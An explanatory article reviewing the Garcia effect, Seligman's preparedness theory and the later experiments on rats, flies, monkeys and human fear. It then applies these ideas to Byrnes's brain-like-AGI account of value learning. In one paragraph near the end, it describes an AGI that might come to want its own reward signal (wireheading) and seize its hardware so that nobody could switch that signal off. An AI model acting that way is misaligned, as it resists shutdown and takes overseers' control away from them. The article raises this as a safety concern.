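# Biological preparedness and the Garcia effect as models for innate biases in value learning

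## What did Garcia and Koelling find, and what did Seligman conclude?

Biological preparedness is the idea that evolution has made some associations easy for a species to learn and others hard. The best-known evidence for it is the Garcia effect, named after the American psychologist John Garcia. Rats that fall ill after drinking learn to avoid the taste of what they drank, while rats that get an electric shock learn to avoid the sights and sounds that came with the drink. The psychologist Martin Seligman based the theory of preparedness on this result in 1970. Steven Byrnes and other writers on AI safety have since used it to think about value learning, the process by which an animal or an AI system comes to want some things and avoid others. They are interested in how simple, built-in circuitry could shape what a flexible learner ends up wanting.

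The term "Garcia effect" has two uses. Some writers mean conditioned taste aversion, which is any learned avoidance of a flavour that came before illness. Others use it more narrowly to mean selective association, in which the cue an animal learns about depends on the outcome that follows. Learning theory could perhaps have explained taste aversion on its own as a curiosity, but selective association was much harder to explain.

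### The assumption that any cue will do

In classical conditioning, which the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov first described, an animal meets a cue, such as a tone, shortly before an outcome that matters to it, such as food or a shock. The cue is called the conditioned stimulus and the outcome the unconditioned stimulus. After enough pairings, the animal reacts to the cue alone. If the cue then keeps arriving without the outcome, the reaction fades, which is called extinction. Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's own actions, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food.

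Behaviourism, the school that dominated American psychology in the mid-twentieth century, tried to explain nearly all behaviour through these two processes. In *From fringe to mainstream*, the philosopher of science Gradowski identifies three principles that behaviourist learning theory took for granted: the outcome must follow soon after the cue, the pairing must be repeated, and any cue the animal can perceive works about as well as any other. The last principle is called equipotentiality. Pavlov wrote that "any natural phenomenon chosen at will may be converted into a conditioned stimulus".

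A whole research programme relied on that principle. If all cues and outcomes are interchangeable, a psychologist can study rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys and expect the resulting laws to hold for every animal and every kind of learning.

In 1951 Garcia left graduate school at Berkeley for the US Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory in San Francisco, where he studied how radiation affects rats. Low doses seemed to do very little. According to the learning psychologist Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, only the rats' drinking changed, and only in the radiation chamber, where they drank from plastic bottles. They drank normally from the glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia and his colleagues guessed that the plastic gave the water a faint taste, which the rats had come to connect with radiation sickness.

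They checked by giving rats saccharin-flavored water during irradiation. The rats later avoided saccharin, and the aversion lasted more than a month after a single pairing, according to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015). (British researchers working on rat poison in the 1940s had already seen rodents survive a small dose of bait and then refuse it.) Garcia also noticed that the irradiated rats seldom avoided the compartment where they had become sick. The rats had spent as long looking at the compartment as tasting the water, so equipotentiality could not explain the difference.

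In 1957, Garcia and Donald Kimeldorf described their results as consistent with accepted ideas about conditioning. Garcia did not openly challenge those ideas until 1966.

### The 1966 experiments

Tastes are hard to compare fairly with other cues because a rat tastes something only when it drinks, whereas lights and noises usually occur whatever it does. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, solved this problem by having each lick at the spout set off a flash and a click. They called water from this spout "bright-noisy" water, and flavoured water "tasty" water.

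They then ran four studies on thirsty rats, in groups of 10, using a different punishment for drinking in each study. X-rays made the rats ill in one study, and lithium chloride, a stomach-upsetting salt dissolved in their drinking water, made them ill in another. The other two studies used electric shocks, immediate in one and delayed in the other. In the lithium and shock studies, the rats drank flavored water accompanied by a flash and a click. In the x-ray study, separate groups got either the flavor or the flash and click. Garcia and Koelling then tested the cues separately by measuring how much the rats drank of flavored water without the flash and click, and of plain water with them.

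| Punishment | Cues during training | What the rats avoided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Separate | Tasty water |
| Lithium chloride | Combined | Tasty water |
| Immediate shock | Combined | Bright-noisy water |
| Delayed shock | Combined | Bright-noisy water |

The difference was statistically significant in every study (p < 0.01), meaning that a gap that large would turn up less than one time in a hundred if the two cues were equivalent. Many retellings, including those by Seligman and *American Scientist*, wrongly describe the irradiated rats as drinking the combined water, though the lithium study supports the same conclusion with combined cues.

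A rat that drinks bright, noisy, tasty water and then falls ill associates the illness with the flavour rather than the flash. The two cues always occur together, so nothing in the rat's training makes one a better predictor of illness than the other. Machine learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learner prefer one explanation of its data to others that fit equally well.

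Garcia and Koelling offered two explanations. The first was that natural selection may have favoured mechanisms that tie taste and smell to internal discomfort, because those senses sample what is about to enter the body. The second, which did not depend on evolutionary history, was that a reaction to the outcome could generalise to whichever cue had a similar pattern over time. Illness and taste might share a pattern of rising and fading, and shock might share a more abrupt pattern with flashes and clicks.

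The delayed-shock study already counts against a crude version of the second idea, in which taste becomes the stronger cue whenever punishment is delayed. Further evidence came from attempts to make shock feel more like illness. In *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, the printed version of a 1980 speech, Garcia reported that several researchers had varied where on the body the shock was applied and how its intensity changed over time, and that the selectivity remained. Garcia was not a neutral source, but the resemblance explanation predicts that these changes would have affected the selectivity.

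Garcia and Koelling repeated the experiment with Frank Ervin and Brenda McGowan in 1968, using food pellets that differed in size or taste. Hungry rats that were shocked after eating learned to avoid pellets of that size, while those made ill learned to avoid the taste.

Garcia's speech includes an observation that bears directly on value learning. Rats can learn to use a flavour as a warning sign to avoid shock. But when a flavour has been followed by illness, a rat offered it again gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor. Garcia took this to mean that the rat now dislikes the flavour itself, and complained that anyone who only weighs the water bottle will miss the change. A rat that expects a shock may drink just as little as one that finds the flavour disgusting.

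In a companion paper, also from 1966, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling tested the principle that outcomes must follow quickly for animals to learn. They gave rats sweet water and then, after various delays, injected them with a drug that causes nausea. Garcia recalled that delays of up to 30 minutes made little difference to the strength of the aversion, and *American Scientist* reports that rats still learned at 75 minutes. The aversion grew from the first pairing to the fourth. Psychologists expected little or no learning about lights and sounds after more than a few seconds, so the brain must somehow retain a taste for much longer to link it with later illness. The following year, the same group showed that rats can also learn to prefer a taste this way. Rats short of thiamine, a vitamin, drank more of a sweet solution if a thiamine injection followed it, and a 30-minute delay again made little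 difference.

*Science* and the *Journal of Comparative and Physiological Psychology* rejected the two 1966 papers, which then appeared in *Psychonomic Science*, a much less prestigious journal. One reviewer objected that nobody knew how x-rays acted as a punishment. Garcia replied that apparently everybody knew how shock did. A researcher who had spent years on delayed reinforcement said the findings were no more likely than bird droppings in a cuckoo clock. Gradowski treats this as a case of an entrenched theory keeping out awkward evidence, and much of the record supports that view. But the critics also had a point, because the selective-association paper had no group that received the cues and punishments unpaired. Other researchers did not properly fill that gap until 1981.

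### Why the crossing matters

Garcia and Koelling found that taste was the better cue for illness, while sights and sounds were the better cue for shock. Because the better cue changed with the punishment, their design ruled out two simpler explanations. If they had used only illness, a sceptic could have argued that rats simply notice tastes more than flashes, and equipotentiality would have needed only a small repair. If they had used only taste and found that illness worked better than shock, illness might just have been the stronger punishment. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and Domjan knows of no earlier study of biological limits on learning that had a convincing one. He adds that the result is symmetrical. People tend to remember it as a discovery about taste and illness, but it is equally about sights, sounds and shock.

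A little algebra shows how deep the problem goes. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published what became the standard mathematical rule for conditioning. After each trial, the strength $V$ of a cue changes by

$$\Delta V_{\text{cue}} = \alpha_{\text{cue}} \times \beta_{\text{outcome}} \times (\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, and $\beta$ is the strength of the outcome. The bracketed term is the prediction error, which is $\lambda$, the most learning the outcome can support, minus the combined strength of all the cues present. An animal therefore learns nothing new from an outcome that the cues already predict.

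When a taste and a light are trained together, both starting from zero, they share the same $\beta$ and the same prediction error on every trial, so their gains differ only through $\alpha$. Their strengths therefore stay in the ratio $\alpha_{\text{taste}} : \alpha_{\text{light}}$, whatever the values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$. If taste is 25 times as strong as light when the outcome is illness, it must also be 25 times as strong when the outcome is shock. Making the shock stronger or weaker changes how fast both cues gain strength, but not which cue is stronger. The rule has the same problem when the cues are trained separately, as in the x-ray study. The ratio can then change, but the more salient cue is still stronger after any given number of trials, until both reach their maximum strength.

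The repair replaces the product $\alpha \times \beta$ with a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome. The figures below are invented for illustration. The maximum is 1, and the learning rates for illness are 0.5 for taste and 0.02 for light.

| Illness trial | Prediction error | Taste gains | Taste reaches | Light gains | Light reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
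| 2 | 0.48 | 0.240 | 0.740 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.115 | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.034 |

After three trials, taste is at about 0.86 and light at about 0.03. The light gains little because its learning rate is low and because taste uses up most of the prediction error that both could have learned from. Swapping the rates for shock produces the crossing, with the light at about 0.86 and taste at about 0.03. No choice of saliences and outcome strengths could produce these four rates, because a table built by multiplying $\alpha$ by $\beta$ must have equal diagonal products, and here they are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

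So the bias must depend on the pairing of cue and outcome. The amended rule does not explain where the bias comes from. Genes could set the four rates, and so could a rat's earlier experience, in which flavours and stomach aches had many chances to occur together.

### Seligman's continuum

Seligman's interest was partly personal. Seligman (1980) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that one evening in 1966 he ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, a tarragon-flavoured egg sauce that was one of his favourite foods. About six hours later he began to vomit. Afterwards the sauce tasted foul to him, and it still did thirteen years later.

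Seligman thought this broke the rules of conditioning in five ways. The delay was far too long. The aversion was selective, since he did not come to dislike the steak or the white plates. It did not fade as laboratory conditioning does. It persisted even though he knew a stomach flu was going around and had good reason not to blame the sauce. And it made evolutionary sense, whereas a tendency to link any two events would not. A single dinner could not prove any of this, but Garcia's papers appeared within weeks and gave Seligman experimental evidence for the long delay and the selectivity.

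Seligman gave his theoretical answer in "On the Generality of the Laws of Learning" (1970), where he proposed a continuum. Animals are *prepared* to learn some associations, *unprepared* for others and *contraprepared* for others still. Rats are prepared to link tastes with illness and contraprepared to link tastes with shock.

Seligman proposed placing an association on the continuum by measuring how much experience an animal needs before it reliably shows the learned response. A prepared association takes a few pairings, an unprepared one takes many, and a contraprepared one takes very many or never forms. With the invented rates from the example above, a cue trained alone reaches half its maximum strength after one pairing at a rate of 0.5, but after 35 pairings at a rate of 0.02. Because a contraprepared association can still form, the theory is consistent with the finding that rats learn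 to connect flavours with shock under the right conditions.

Most of Seligman's paper covers examples of the same unevenness outside taste aversion. Pigeons start pecking a lit key when grain follows the light, even though pecking doesn't produce the grain. Cats have trouble learning to lick themselves to escape from a box, and dogs do not learn to yawn for food. Animals readily learn to avoid shock with their natural defensive movements, but struggle to learn to avoid it with movements used in feeding. Dogs also show a second crossed pattern, in which they have difficulty using a signal's *location* to decide whether to respond and its *quality* to decide which way to go. Seligman placed human language on the continuum too, along with what the psychologist Gordon Allport called the functional autonomy of motives, in which people keep wanting something after the need that first made them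 want it has gone.

Seligman ended by speculating that the laws of learning might change along the continuum of preparedness, so that prepared associations form by different mechanisms, fade at different rates and respond differently to reasoning.

Seligman's measure, the number of pairings needed to learn an association, can show that some associations form faster than others but not that natural selection is the reason, though the word "prepared" makes it easy to assume this. Seligman recalled that sympathetic readers had found the idea "a bit ill-defined". By 1980 he considered the article a failure, despite its more than 300 citations. He had hoped psychologists would start to map how associations differ across species and ways of life, but most had kept looking for similarities.

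Seligman extended the idea to fear in *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971, republished in 2016), where he argued that ordinary conditioning explains phobias poorly. Laboratory fears fade quickly once the shocks stop, but phobias persist. In theory any object could become frightening, yet phobias cluster around a limited, non-arbitrary set. People often acquire them in a single episode, and arguments do little to change them. Seligman saw the same features in his own learned aversion to a sauce, and proposed that phobias are highly prepared learning.

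That made the theory testable. If Seligman was right, people should learn to fear prepared objects faster than neutral ones, lose the fear more slowly, and keep it even when told that the danger is over. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning*, a study of human fear conditioning, notes in its introduction that experiments on these predictions have given the theory varying support.

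## Is the bias innate, and does it lie in learning itself?

Calling the Garcia effect an innate learning bias assumes that the rats really learned a link between cue and outcome, that they can do so without long experience of food and injury, and that the selectivity arises where the brain forms associations rather than in what a rat notices or how it reacts. Experiments have largely settled the first two points, but psychologists still disagree about the third.

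### Learning or heightened sensitivity

Because Garcia and Koelling had no control groups, nobody could tell how much an untrained rat would have drunk. As Domjan explains, the rats might not have learned which cue came before which outcome. Illness might make a rat wary of tastes, and shock might make it jumpy about lights and noises. Psychologists call such a heightened reaction sensitisation.

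In 1972 Domjan and N. E. Wilson repeated the experiment with extra rats that got only a harmless saline injection, and found the same crossed pattern. This did not persuade critics, and Domjan thought them unfair until he read a 1976 review by Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland, who suggested that each punishment might turn a rat's attention towards a different kind of cue. Such sensitisation could produce Garcia and Koelling's double dissociation without any learning. Saline-injected rats cannot test this idea, because they are never ill or shocked.

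Domjan and Van Miller found this selective sensitisation in 1981. Rats that had just been shocked avoided a spout that set off an unfamiliar light or noise, but reacted normally to tastes. Rats that had received lithium 35 minutes earlier avoided an unfamiliar taste, but not lights or noises. The effects wore off within five minutes of the shock and within six hours of the lithium.

Such brief sensitisation could still distort an experiment whose training trials are close together, because the punishment on one trial might change what the rat attends to on the next. Miller and Domjan therefore gave each rat a single training trial. They also gave every conditioned rat both punishments, a day apart, with only one following the cue.

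| Day 1 | Day 2 | Avoidance of the cue on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then illness | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Light, then shock | Illness | Almost complete |
| Light, then saline | Saline | Baseline |
| Saccharin, then illness | Shock | Almost complete |
| Saccharin, then shock | Illness | No sign of learning |
| Saccharin, then saline | Saline | Baseline |

On the days in between, the rats spent time in the apparatus without cues or punishments, so that any fear of the place itself would fade.

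The order of events makes the result more convincing. The rats that avoided the light were those shocked on day 1, straight after exposure to it. If leftover sensitisation were responsible, the rats shocked on day 2 should have avoided it instead, because their shock was more recent. The same pattern held for saccharin and illness, so avoidance depended on which punishment had followed the cue.

The evidence for this conclusion is good but comes from few people. Domjan counts about three thousand published reports of conditioned taste aversion, but fewer than a dozen that test both kinds of cue with both kinds of outcome. Five of those came from Domjan and his colleagues, and two from Garcia's group.

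### Newborn rats and forty generations of flies

In 1974 the psychologist T. J. Testa argued that adult rats might learn their selectivity from experience, since every meal pairs a taste with feelings in the gut. A direct test would require rearing rats so that tastes predict pain as often as they predict nausea, which is hard to arrange. Domjan's group tested very young rats instead.

Newborn rats cannot see or hear yet, so the researchers replaced the light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard under the pup's feet. They infused saccharin into the pup's mouth as the taste. Five-day-old pups that received lithium swallowed less saccharin afterwards but did not avoid cardboard, while pups that received shocks avoided cardboard but not saccharin. G. A. Gemberling and Domjan then found the same pattern in one-day-old pups.

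Unlike adults, the one-day-old pups learned the taste aversion only if the lithium injection came immediately, and a delay of 30 or 90 minutes abolished it. Shock worked only while the pup was still standing on the cardboard. Selectivity and learning over long delays are therefore separable, although Seligman's dinner anecdote and most popular accounts combine them. The ability to learn across a delay developed later, on about the same schedule as other forms of working memory.

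One-day-old rat pups have had little time to learn that tastes go with stomach trouble. They might have learned it in the womb, but that account would also need to explain how a rat could learn there to connect textures with pain. The evidence from pups does not settle every question about Garcia and Koelling's original explanations, however. If cues and outcomes that rise and fall in similar ways are easier to link, newborns could show the same preference without evolution having prepared those particular pairs.

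Fruit flies provide direct evidence that natural selection can produce this kind of bias. Aimee Dunlap, a biologist who ran the main experiment with David Stephens, told the University of Missouri–St. Louis (2014) that earlier explanations of prepared learning were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". It is easy to invent an evolutionary story for a bias that already exists, so Dunlap and Stephens predicted which bias would evolve and then bred flies to test the prediction.

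In an experiment described in *Sinking In* (Heyes, Chater and Dwyer, 2020), flies chose where to lay eggs on surfaces that differed in colour and odour, after experience with quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. In some populations, colour reliably showed which surface to avoid and odour did not. For example, if flies had met quinine on a blue, banana-scented surface, the researchers kept only the eggs laid away from blue, whatever the scent. In other populations, they made odour the reliable guide. After 40 generations, flies from the first kind of population learned about colour but not odour, and flies from the second kind learned about odour but not colour.

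In *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014), Stephens stresses that this experiment differed from ordinary selective breeding. Instead of picking out flies with a particular trait, he and Dunlap set up environments with different statistics, and these determined which flies had offspring. The flies evolved a bias toward the cue that had been reliable over many generations, as rats are usually thought to have done.

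Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki got a less specific result in an earlier fly experiment, published in 2002. They paired quinine with orange or pineapple and raised each new generation from eggs laid on the fruit without quinine. After 45 generations the flies learned faster about both fruits, and also about tomato and apple, which their ancestors had not encountered in the experiment. Comparison flies that were never exposed to quinine showed no such change. Selection can evidently improve a species' learning in general or its learning from one kind of cue.

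Neither experiment reproduces the full Garcia effect, because quinine was the only bad outcome. A fly that evolved to pay more attention to colour would learn more about colour whatever outcome followed.

### Noticing, associating and reacting

Heyes and colleagues argue that evolution mostly left the mechanisms of association unchanged. They distinguish "central" processes, the inference and memory that connect one event with another, from "peripheral" processes, which include perception, movement, and the attention and motivation that adjust both. They compare this to upgrading a computer's scanner and printer while keeping the same processor. They also expect this on general grounds, because jaws and teeth can adapt to a new diet without affecting anything else, whereas changes to a deeply interconnected system such as digestion tend to cause damage elsewhere.

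They argue that Garcia and Koelling's result "has not withstood the test of time". They point out that rats learn to avoid a flavour followed by shock if the interval between them is longer. Rats also learn to connect lights, sounds and places with illness, which is easier to see when researchers record how much a rat moves, or which places it avoids, instead of only how much it drinks.

Heyes and colleagues' best evidence comes from experiments that paired pleasant flavours with injections of either lithium, which causes nausea, or concentrated salt solution, which causes internal pain. The rats cut their drinking equally fast in both cases, but they gaped in disgust at the flavour linked to nausea and froze in fear at the one linked to pain. They also gaped in places paired with nausea and froze in places paired with pain. Heyes and colleagues conclude that evolution specialised the reaction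 to expected illness rather than the link between taste and illness.

That is good evidence for specialised reactions but weaker evidence against specialised learning, because under Seligman's theory rats can still learn taste–shock links with difficulty. To show that the difficulty has disappeared, an experimenter would have to compare all four combinations of cue and outcome under the same conditions. Five years before Heyes and colleagues, Domjan noted that rats had learned taste–shock links under conditions very different from those of the selective-association experiments. The salt injections are also limited as evidence because they hurt inside the body. Garcia and Koelling's evolutionary explanation was that taste is tied to *internal* discomfort, so they would have expected rats to learn quickly to link a flavour with internal pain.

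The single-trial experiment also weakens the peripheral account. A rat meets the light or the saccharin before it can know whether illness or shock is coming, so an inborn tendency to notice tastes could not produce the crossed result. The rats that got saccharin and then shock drank normally, which is evidence against the idea that the rats learned all four links equally well but failed to show two of them. A rat that had learned to fear saccharin should have drunk less of it.

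Miller tested the role of reactions more directly in 1984. In one experiment, he removed the spout after training and measured how long the rats stayed near where it had been. Rats made ill avoided the place if the spout had delivered a taste but not if it had set off a light, and shocked rats did the opposite. In another, he infused saccharin into the rats' mouths through a tube and played bursts of noise, so the rats didn't have to drink. Shocked rats froze at the noise, and sick rats gaped and wiped their chins at the taste.

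Domjan takes both experiments as proof that the selectivity lies in the association. The spout experiment is more persuasive, because a rat can avoid a place out of either disgust or fear. Freezing and gaping are less informative. If illness produces disgust whatever the cue, a rat that had linked the noise with illness would not be expected to freeze, so the absence of freezing is weak evidence of what it learned.

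Heyes and colleagues concede that the rat studies "do not prove a negative" and that central learning might be specialised, but they argue that the evidence for such specialisation is no longer compelling. This claim seems too strong for the ordinary version of the Garcia effect, with equal conditions and both outcomes. Something in these rats depends on the pairing of cue and outcome, and neither a fixed bias in attention nor a difference in reactions explains it well.

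Another possibility is that a rat's brain searches its memory for recent tastes when the rat falls ill, and for recent sights and sounds when it is shocked. The rule that then updates the association could be the same in both cases. This search could be described as attention to memories or as part of learning itself. In machine learning it would count as credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier cue, thought or action gets credit or blame for a reward or punishment.

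In *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, Lotem and Halpern (2025) propose a model in which evolution jointly adjusts which inputs an animal takes in and how quickly memories of those inputs strengthen and fade. Suppose a memory gains 1 unit each time an event occurs, loses 0.1 units a minute, and becomes permanent at 4 units. The memory of an event that happens every five minutes becomes permanent in about half an hour, while the memory of an hourly event never does. Small changes to these settings can make the same learner keep quite different associations. They place the Garcia effect among the mechanisms that select inputs, including those that set how far apart in time two events can be and still become linked. Like Heyes, they see no need for a separate kind of learning, but they give natural selection much more influence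 over the settings of the learning process.

Heyes and colleagues propose an experiment that could show whether selection changes the associations themselves or only attention. Researchers would breed flies in an environment where colour predicts quinine and odour predicts a change in temperature. If selection changes the associations, the flies should get better at linking colour with quinine and odour with temperature, but not colour with temperature or odour with quinine. If it changes only attention, they should get better at linking either cue with either outcome. Anyone who tries this will probably have to start with new flies, because Dunlap's laboratory reports, in Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, that it lost its evolved populations during the pandemic shutdown.

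### Are people prepared to fear snakes?

Seligman's predictions about phobias have fared worse than the rat findings. Many experiments have tested whether a fear of snakes or spiders fades more slowly than other fears. In a typical test, volunteers get a mild shock after seeing some pictures in a set that includes snakes or spiders and flowers or mushrooms. Researchers measure sweating by the skin's electrical conductance, then stop the shocks and watch how quickly the response fades.

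In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 such experiments from 23 studies, with 1,887 participants. Fear of snakes and spiders faded more slowly in 10 of the experiments (31%), and the other 22 (69%) did not support the prediction. Most of the positive results came from the laboratory of the Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman in the 1970s and early 1980s.

Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objects that counting positive and negative results is misleading when studies are too small. A small study will usually miss a small effect, so most results can be negative even when the effect is real. Del Giudice recounted the tests, treating six experiments that shared one analysis as a single test, leaving out a study that never tested the prediction, and reclassifying another. The recount gave 11 positive results out of 26.

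Del Giudice then looked at how far below the usual 0.05 threshold the significant p-values fell. There were more very small values than there would be if researchers had only been picking out lucky results, which suggests that some of the effect is real. But it is probably tiny. With Öhman's studies removed, he roughly estimated that it accounts for about 1% of the relevant variation in people's responses. Detecting that reliably would take between 100 and 230 participants, depending on how consistent each person's responses are, and the median study had 54. He concludes that preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias but that psychologists should not yet dismiss it, and he calls for large studies with their analyses registered in advance.

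The evidence on Seligman's other predictions is also thin. *Faster acquisition of conditioned fear to fear-relevant than to nonfear-relevant conditional stimuli* reports that people began to distinguish the picture paired with a shock from the safe one sooner when the pictures showed snakes and spiders than when they showed fish and birds. Heyes and colleagues reply that researchers have rarely observed this advantage, and that telling people the shocks are over does reduce the fear.

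Even a slower fade might have nothing to do with learning. Rescorla and Holland had raised this worry about rats, and Lovibond and colleagues (1993) raised it about people in *Resistance to extinction of fear-relevant stimuli*, suggesting that expecting a shock might make anyone more reactive to snakes. Lovibond's team trained volunteers on single pictures, then showed the pictures in pairs, such as a snake with a mushroom and a mountain with a flower. Only one picture in each pair had come with shock. In the snake and mushroom pair, it was the snake for half the volunteers and the mushroom for the other half.

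Lovibond and colleagues found that the snake-and-mushroom pair produced an unusually strong response whether the snake had been the dangerous picture or had always been safe. This is the expected result if a snake simply heightens the response. If people learn to fear snakes especially well, the response should have been unusually strong only when the snake had been the dangerous picture.

More than twenty years later, *Enhanced sensitization to animal, interpersonal, and intergroup fear-relevant stimuli* (Lipp, Cronin and colleagues, 2015) again found heightened responses to frightening pictures, this time using the procedure that sets the shock level before an experiment begins. It found no evidence that people learn such fears selectively in a single trial. Miller and Domjan's rats still showed selective learning once sensitisation was ruled out, whereas in people sensitisation seems to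 account for most of the effect.

People do appear to pay special attention to snakes and spiders. Heyes and colleagues cite a study of infants aged six to nine months whose heart rates dropped more when they watched snakes than when they watched elephants. A falling heart rate is a sign of interest, whereas fear normally raises it. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* describes an experiment in which 53% of adults noticed and identified a spider that appeared unexpectedly, compared with 10% for a housefly. The infant study is better evidence that the bias is inborn, because the adults had a lifetime to learn about spiders. In *Preparedness and phobias* (online 2010), Davey offers another alternative to evolved associations: a general tendency to expect bad outcomes from things that already seem threatening.

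The best evidence for Seligman's view comes from monkeys. Rhesus monkeys reared in a laboratory learned to fear snakes by watching other monkeys react fearfully to them, and In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears* reports that the fear had not weakened three months later. In experiments published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka edited videos so that a monkey seemed to show the same fear of either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the videos came to fear the snakes but not the flowers. But when pictures of snakes and flowers signalled food instead, monkeys learned about both equally well.

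The food test matters because a snake that merely attracted more attention should also have been a better signal for food. It isn't conclusive, since animals with enough practice on a food task may reach similar scores even if one picture was more eye-catching. Still, it is the closest thing in fear research to Garcia and Koelling's crossed design, and Heyes and colleagues do not discuss it. Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, went much further, proposing an evolved fear module, centred on the brain's amygdala, that responds to ancient threats automatically and largely escapes conscious control. The later human experiments give that larger theory little support.

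A bias in attention can still strongly affect what an animal comes to want. Newly hatched chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they encounter, which in nature is usually their mother. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) describes how chicks with no experience of faces or animals already prefer to approach face-like patterns and things that move like a living creature. A chick still has to learn what its own mother looks like, but these inborn preferences make it likely to learn about her rather than some other object.

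## How does Byrnes use the effect to explain where values come from?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses the Garcia effect to show how genes could shape what an animal learns to want without specifying it in advance. The example comes from the ninth post of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", a series he published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. In the series, Byrnes considers how to safely use artificial general intelligence (AGI) if someone builds it on the brain's principles of learning. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do everything people can.

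### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes thinks it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and improve only with experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix its circuits, which run reflexes and send rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Squirrels and people could have similar learning algorithms and still turn out very differently because their Steering Subsystems reward different things, such as burying nuts in the squirrel's case.

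People want cake, but genes cannot contain a rule about cake, because nothing determines in advance which neurons in the cortex will represent it. Byrnes explains this desire with the Thought Assessor, a learned predictor that links thoughts to signals the Steering Subsystem can use. He thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, each trained to predict a different signal, such as a sweet taste, nausea or crying.

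Suppose someone bites into an unfamiliar cake. A sweetness signal arrives while they are thinking about eating it, and the sweetness predictor strengthens its connections from the neurons active in that thought. Later, just thinking about the cake produces a prediction of sweetness. The Steering Subsystem's fixed circuits cannot represent cake, but they can respond to "sweet taste expected". They make eating the cake more attractive if the person is hungry, and make even the idea of it unpleasant if the person feels sick.

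According to Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, this theory has some support from neuroscience but is "far from validated in its details". Part of the support comes from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. A brain would need roughly this layout to train many separate predictors. Learning from scratch is more contentious. Byrnes's *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents of the idea, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the cortex contains specialised innate modules.

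### Wiring as a prior

Byrnes's basic rule for credit assignment is "Whatever thought is active right now gets the credit." This rule can credit the wrong thought, as in a story he retells from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. She felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, thought she had found true love, and discovered that evening that she was coming down with flu.

Byrnes does not write the rule as an equation, but a simple version is easy to state. Suppose a predictor's output is $\hat{s} = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the activity of input $i$ and $w_i$ is the strength of its connection. When the true signal $s$ arrives, each connection changes by

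$$\Delta w_i = \eta \, (s - \hat{s}) \, x_i$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. Only active inputs gain or lose strength. As in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, learning stops once the prediction is right, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers" because the first idea that predicts a signal well tends to keep the credit.

Each predictor can have its own set of inputs. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive signals from the insular cortex, which processes taste, but none from the areas that process sights and sounds. It then couldn't learn about a flash, however reliably the flash came before illness. The predictor that makes a rat freeze may instead receive signals about sights and sounds but not taste. Together, these missing connections are equivalent to setting two of the four learning rates in the amended Rescorla–Wagner rule to zero.

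Byrnes compares the missing connections to a prior, a belief that a learner holds before seeing any evidence. A nausea predictor with only taste inputs works like a learner that starts out certain that only taste can help predict nausea.

Byrnes gives two reasons why evolution might cut a predictor off from some information. First, a good prior speeds up learning, which matters when an animal learns by being poisoned. Second, a predictor is one component of a larger system, so making it more accurate does not always help the whole animal. Byrnes gives no example of the second reason, but a rat that fell ill in its burrow could be one. It might predict nausea slightly better by treating the burrow as a warning sign, but it would then feel sick at home.

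Byrnes says only that the rat results "might reflect" such wiring. A complete restriction is hard to defend because rats can learn to link other cues with illness. They also gape in places where they have felt nauseous, which is especially hard to reconcile with a complete restriction because gaping is the reaction a prediction of nausea should produce. The smells of those places might explain some of the gaping. A more natural explanation is that the nausea predictor has weak connections from the other senses, so it learns about them slowly.

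The wiring account fits the selective learning of newborn rats well, since the connections could be present at birth. Asterisk describes Thought Assessors a little differently, as starting with many inputs and keeping those that prove useful. Selectivity would then come mostly from experience, which makes the newborn rats' selective learning harder to explain.

Byrnes considers credit assignment central to AI safety because it determines what a brain-like AGI would come to want. Knowing that something would be rewarding is not enough to make someone want it. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would produce intense feelings, imagining it leaves him mostly unmoved because his Thought Assessors learn from experience and hardly at all from neuroscience papers. Knowledge can also fail to remove an aversion, as when Seligman remained disgusted by the sauce despite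 knowing about the stomach flu.

An AGI might also assign credit to the wrong idea. If it has a concept of its own reward signal, that concept will predict reward well, and the AGI may come to want the signal itself. It might then try to seize control of its hardware so that nobody could switch the signal off. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. Byrnes suggests that designers might reduce the danger with the same tools he sees in taste aversion, by controlling which concepts can receive credit and when, but he doubts that this would remove the danger entirely.

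### Blame that arrives late

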